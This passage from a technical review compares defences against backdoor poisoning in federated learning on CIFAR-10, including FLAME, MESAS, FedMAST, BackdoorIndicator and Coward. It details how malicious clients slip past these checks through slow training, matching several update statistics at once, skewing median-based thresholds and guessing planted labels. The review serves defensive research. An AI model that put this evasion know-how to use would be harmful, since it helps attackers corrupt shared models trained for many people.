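In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai (2024) show how well small steps can work against FLAME. They divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among 100 clients (α = 0.2) and drew ten per round. Honest clients used a learning rate of 0.05, and one malicious client trained on images with a pixel trigger. All results in the table are percentages.

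| Malicious client's learning rate | Attack success rate | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 |
| 0.025 | 88.1 | 1.6 | 44.0 |
| 0.04 | 90.8 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| 0.055 | 13.0 | 100.0 | 33.6 |

FLAME rejected about four clients per round in every case. At the lowest learning rate, all four were honest. Training at a fifth of the honest rate reduced the attacker's success by only a few points compared with the faster attacks that FLAME partly missed. FLAME keeps no record of each client, so this experiment does not show whether a defence that follows clients over time would have caught the slow attack.

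### Whether the change must show in the statistics

The cryptographic constructions described earlier leave no trace that a server could feasibly find, but they assume the attacker trains the whole model. Whether an ordinary malicious client can pass depends on how much freedom the measured statistics leave it.

On ResNet-18, MESAS calculates 114 numbers from about 11 million parameters. Keeping those numbers within the ranges typical of honest clients restricts an update very little. These limits might still rule out an effective backdoor, for example if every trigger required an unusually concentrated change. However, no paper discussed here proves this for its own statistics, and the evidence comes only from testing individual attacks.

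Success against six known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will detect a seventh. Without the signed spectral drift score, for example, FedMAST would have had 22 features and missed about 70% of LGA's updates.

### Whether the metrics interlock

MESAS relies most directly on the idea that making one statistic look ordinary disturbs another. Krauß and Dmitrienko describe a chain of these effects. Scaling an update to give it an ordinary Euclidean distance also changes its cosine distance. Correcting the cosine distance may then change COUNT, the number of parameters that increased. A backdoor that keeps all three ordinary could still change the variance, and using a few extreme values to restore the variance would show in MIN or MAX.

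They also argue that COUNT, MIN and MAX resist gradient-based optimisation. COUNT depends only on signs, and the sign function has a gradient of zero, so ordinary training cannot use it as an objective. MIN and MAX each depend on a single parameter at a time, so if training reduces the largest change, the second largest may take its place.

The paper's own experiments with adaptive attackers support only part of this. An attacker who could balance several objectives at once matched the Euclidean distance, the cosine distance, MIN and MAX, so the extremes did not resist adaptation. The attack then showed up in VAR and COUNT. In a few experiments the attacker also matched VAR, but main-task accuracy fell sharply, and no attacker matched COUNT.

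A zero gradient hinders one method of searching, but backdoored updates with an ordinary count may still exist. Fenaux and colleagues note that an attacker can optimise a substitute when a defence's own score has no useful gradient. COUNT also gives a change of one millionth the same weight as a change of one tenth, so an ordinary count does little to restrict the changes that most affect the model's output.

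The interlocking claim has a more general problem. Honest updates have ordinary values on all six metrics, so the metrics cannot conflict with one another, only with the backdoor. Links between metrics can even reduce the attacker's work. For example, EUCL and VAR can determine COS, as explained earlier, so these three metrics may impose only two conditions.

*Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) weakens the argument that an attacker cannot balance so many objectives. It presents AutoAdapt, which adapts an update to several metrics at once without a manual search for the right settings. Each metric may lie anywhere within a valid range, which is easier than reaching one exact value. AutoAdapt made the paper's tests 15 times faster, and the paper presents it as a challenge to defences that rely on multiple metrics. However, the resulting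 backdoor must also work, and that depends on how narrow the honest clients' ranges are.

### FedMAST against an attacker who knows its design

A good way to test whether hiding evidence of an attack in one statistic makes it appear in another would be to compare the same attack before and after it hides a particular trace. CovertLayers, the disguised version of BC-Layers that Subramanian and colleagues built to test FedMAST, comes close to allowing this comparison. Its attacker trains its own models to estimate what honest updates look like and bases the disguise on them.

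FedMAST rejected every malicious update. Over the last 100 rounds, the attack success rate was 0.95% with FedMAST and 26.23% with FLAME, while main-task accuracy was 94.77% and 90.43%, respectively. Over all 200 rounds, the attack success rate was 1.53% with FedMAST and 32.84% with FLAME. In a separate test on handwriting data, CovertLayers succeeded on 0.14% of triggered images.

The round, history and squeeze-pair scores each flagged at least 99.5% of CovertLayers updates, about the same as for BC-Layers without the disguise. These are strong results, but they don't show that evidence moves elsewhere when an attacker hides it, because this attacker failed to hide it.

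One reason may be that CovertLayers prioritizes the strength of the backdoor, relaxing the disguise in stages if it weakens the backdoor too much. The experiment therefore does not measure what an attacker could achieve by accepting a weak effect in each round and waiting.

The attacker also could not see the current honest updates or FedMAST's thresholds and stored history. It did not optimise against the spectral drift score, the part of FedMAST that mattered most against LGA. Subramanian and colleagues leave to future work attackers who target that score and attackers who return under new identities.

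### Whether the server knows the honest range

Malicious clients can influence the server's estimate of what is normal. FedMAST sets most of its thresholds at the median plus three scaled median absolute deviations (MADs). Suppose a statistic is normally distributed among honest clients, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all malicious clients share one high value. For a large number of clients, the estimates become:

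| Malicious share | Median | Scaled MAD | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| 45% | 1.34 | 4.0 | 13.2 |

If 30% of clients are malicious, they could all be six of the honest clients' standard deviations above the honest mean and still pass. This is mainly because they nearly double the median absolute deviation (MAD), while the median moves by only slightly more than half a standard deviation. Clustering would easily separate groups this far apart, so the weakness is in the threshold rule, not the statistic.

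The same calculation applies to a history that the server collects while malicious clients take part. To reduce this risk, FedMAST leaves out suspicious rounds when it builds its history during training, and from the other rounds it stores only accepted updates whose highest score is at or below the round's median. But a malicious update that looks ordinary can still enter the history. The rule also favours the most ordinary honest clients, so the stored range may be too narrow for unusual ones.

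The main experiments use a fixed, attack-free history. This avoids contamination, but the history can become outdated because honest updates change as the model learns. When a whole round lies far from the history, FedMAST stops using distance from it, which prevents the server from rejecting every client but also removes one source of evidence.

### When the attacker sees every honest update

Fenaux and colleagues give the attacker information that the CovertLayers attacker lacked, including the defence's settings and the current honest updates. Their theory, Hammer and Anvil, classifies attacks by how far malicious updates lie from honest ones on average. Filters and robust averaging work best against large deviations. Updates with small deviations pass these defences but produce weaker backdoors, which the server may be able to remove by further training the global model on clean data.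 Neither kind of defence stops all of these attacks on its own.

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks against all 13 defences described earlier as broken, but tested only some of those attacks. They didn't test their attacks on MARS and AlignIns, but expect them to work because both defences use similar principles to defences they did break. They also didn't test MESAS, whose code was not public, but predict that it would fail in the same way as Multi-Metrics, the defence by Huang and colleagues that combines three distances.

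The table shows their results for three filters on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The last four columns give percentages for eight malicious clients.

| Filter | Malicious clients needed to break it | Attack success rate, filter alone | Attack success rate, with fine-tuning | Main-task accuracy, filter alone | Main-task accuracy, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 99.98 | 26.87 | 79.90 | 76.03 |
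| FLAME | 2 | 98.25 | 13.66 | 80.06 | 74.86 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99.30 | 35.51 | 78.61 | 79.56 |

Combining metrics made the attack harder, since Multi-Metrics withstood up to three malicious clients. But with four, the attack's success rate was 98.86%, and when clients' data differed (α = 0.5), two were enough for the attack to succeed. This is direct evidence against the conclusion of the four-premise argument, at least for three distances and an attacker with complete information.

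Fine-tuning relies on a weaker version of that argument, in which the filter can let some backdoors through if they are weak enough for fine-tuning to remove. The three combinations in the table survived every test, although Fenaux and colleagues appear to count a defence as broken only when the attack success rate reaches 50%. A backdoor that works on 35.51% of triggered images could still do harm. Combining fine-tuning with a limit on update length, or with a median of group averages, failed against two to four malicious clients.

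The combinations were tested with the attacks designed for the filters. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an attack that is optimal against a filter is also optimal against the combination, because it already deviates as far as the filter allows. This argument assumes that distance alone determines whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could remove one change much more easily than another of the same length, so an attacker who adapted to both the filter and the fine-tuning might do better.

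### Planting a task and checking the response

A server can also change the global model before sending it out, then check how each client's training affects that change. Li and Dai base their version, BackdoorIndicator, on the finding that a backdoor fades during ordinary training but lasts longer if someone plants a second one with the same target label. They attribute this to inputs with a trigger falling outside the distribution of ordinary images in the target class.

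The server trains the model on images unrelated to the task, each given a random label from the task. Honest training should erase these associations, while a malicious client's backdoor should preserve those that share its target label. On CIFAR-10, the server rejects a client if, for any one label, its model still predicts that label for more than 95% of the images that were given it.

The method requires unrelated images, but it doesn't need client data, history or an honest majority. The server must inspect each client's model, so the method doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

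Li and Dai tested 48 combinations of trigger, training method and starting round on CIFAR-10, each with one malicious client and very uneven data. BackdoorIndicator rejected between 16.8% and 99.2% of malicious updates, while FLAME never rejected more than 5.2%. The attack success rate with BackdoorIndicator was at most 34.2%. But BackdoorIndicator also rejected between 15.0% and 41.4% of honest updates.

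*Coward* attributes many of these false positives to the fact that neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to one class with high confidence. An honest client's model can therefore exceed the 95% limit by accident. In *Coward*'s own test, described earlier, the server instead rejects clients whose models have lost the planted response, meaning that they give it for fewer than 5% of the marked images. This test relies on the attacker's backdoor having a different target label from the planted response.

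The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 when the malicious client used a faint trigger and half the learning rate of the honest clients. PGD limits the length of the update, and Chameleon is designed to make the backdoor last longer. Each cell gives the percentage of malicious updates rejected, followed by the percentage of honest updates rejected.

| Attack | FLAME | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
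|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on poisoned data | 30.5 / 29.9 | 93.0 / 34.7 | 100.0 / 3.3 |
| PGD | 12.0 / 31.8 | 92.0 / 34.1 | 97.5 / 4.2 |
| Neurotoxin | 30.0 / 29.9 | 52.5 / 31.7 | 99.5 / 7.8 |
| Chameleon | 10.0 / 32.2 | 87.0 / 33.8 | 94.5 / 9.1 |

FLAME did no better than random rejection here, and both active checks did much better. But the two findings behind those checks also suggest a weakness in *Coward*. A backdoor with the same target label as the planted response should help to preserve that response, so the server would accept the client. With ten classes, an attacker who picks a target at random has a one in ten chance of matching the label. In a test with seven independent attackers among ten clients, *Coward* caught 86.2% of malicious updates, compared with at least 98.5% in the other tests with several attackers. The lower rate is consistent with one of the seven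 passing in almost every round, although a matching label is only one possible explanation.

*Coward* also tests its method against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to imitate the planted response, but has to guess its label. When the attacker guessed a new label every round, the method rejected 62.5% of malicious updates, down from 100%. The attack success rate in the global model rose only from 10.1% to 22.9%. Imitating the response interfered with the attacker's own backdoor, whose success rate in the malicious client's model fell from 98.9% to 73.9%.

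This experiment does not show how strong a backdoor could become if the attacker learned the correct label and no longer had to guess. Much smaller training steps might also leave more of the planted response intact. The slow attacks on *Coward* used half the honest clients' learning rate, while the attack that FLAME missed in every round used one fifth.
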